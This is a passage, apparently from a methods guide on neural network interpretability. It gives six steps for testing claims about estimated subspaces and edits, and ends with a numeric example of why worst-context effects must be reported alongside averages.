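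| This edit is harmless | A small effect in the worst case, at the planned size |

For any claim that goes beyond a single case, a reasonable test has six steps:

1. Before estimating anything, declare the contexts, perturbation sizes, horizons, state coordinates and cutoff.
2. Use a split-half baseline to measure how much estimates differ within one context.
3. Report the worst context as well as the average, with the number of contexts tested.
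4. Repeat the estimate on a network with random weights, and compare its predictions with those from simple variance.
5. Intervene on held-out inputs at the planned size, in directions that the estimate ranks low as well as high.
6. For a negative claim, search deliberately for inputs that break it, such as words that are known to move the gates.

Suppose the subspaces estimated from the two halves of each context overlap by 0.90, those from different contexts overlap by 0.88, and deleting the directions outside one fixed subspace removes 2% of the output energy on average but 40% in the worst context. These results would support using that subspace to compress the network for typical text, but not calling an edit in the deleted directions harmless, because those directions carry a large part of the output in at least one context.
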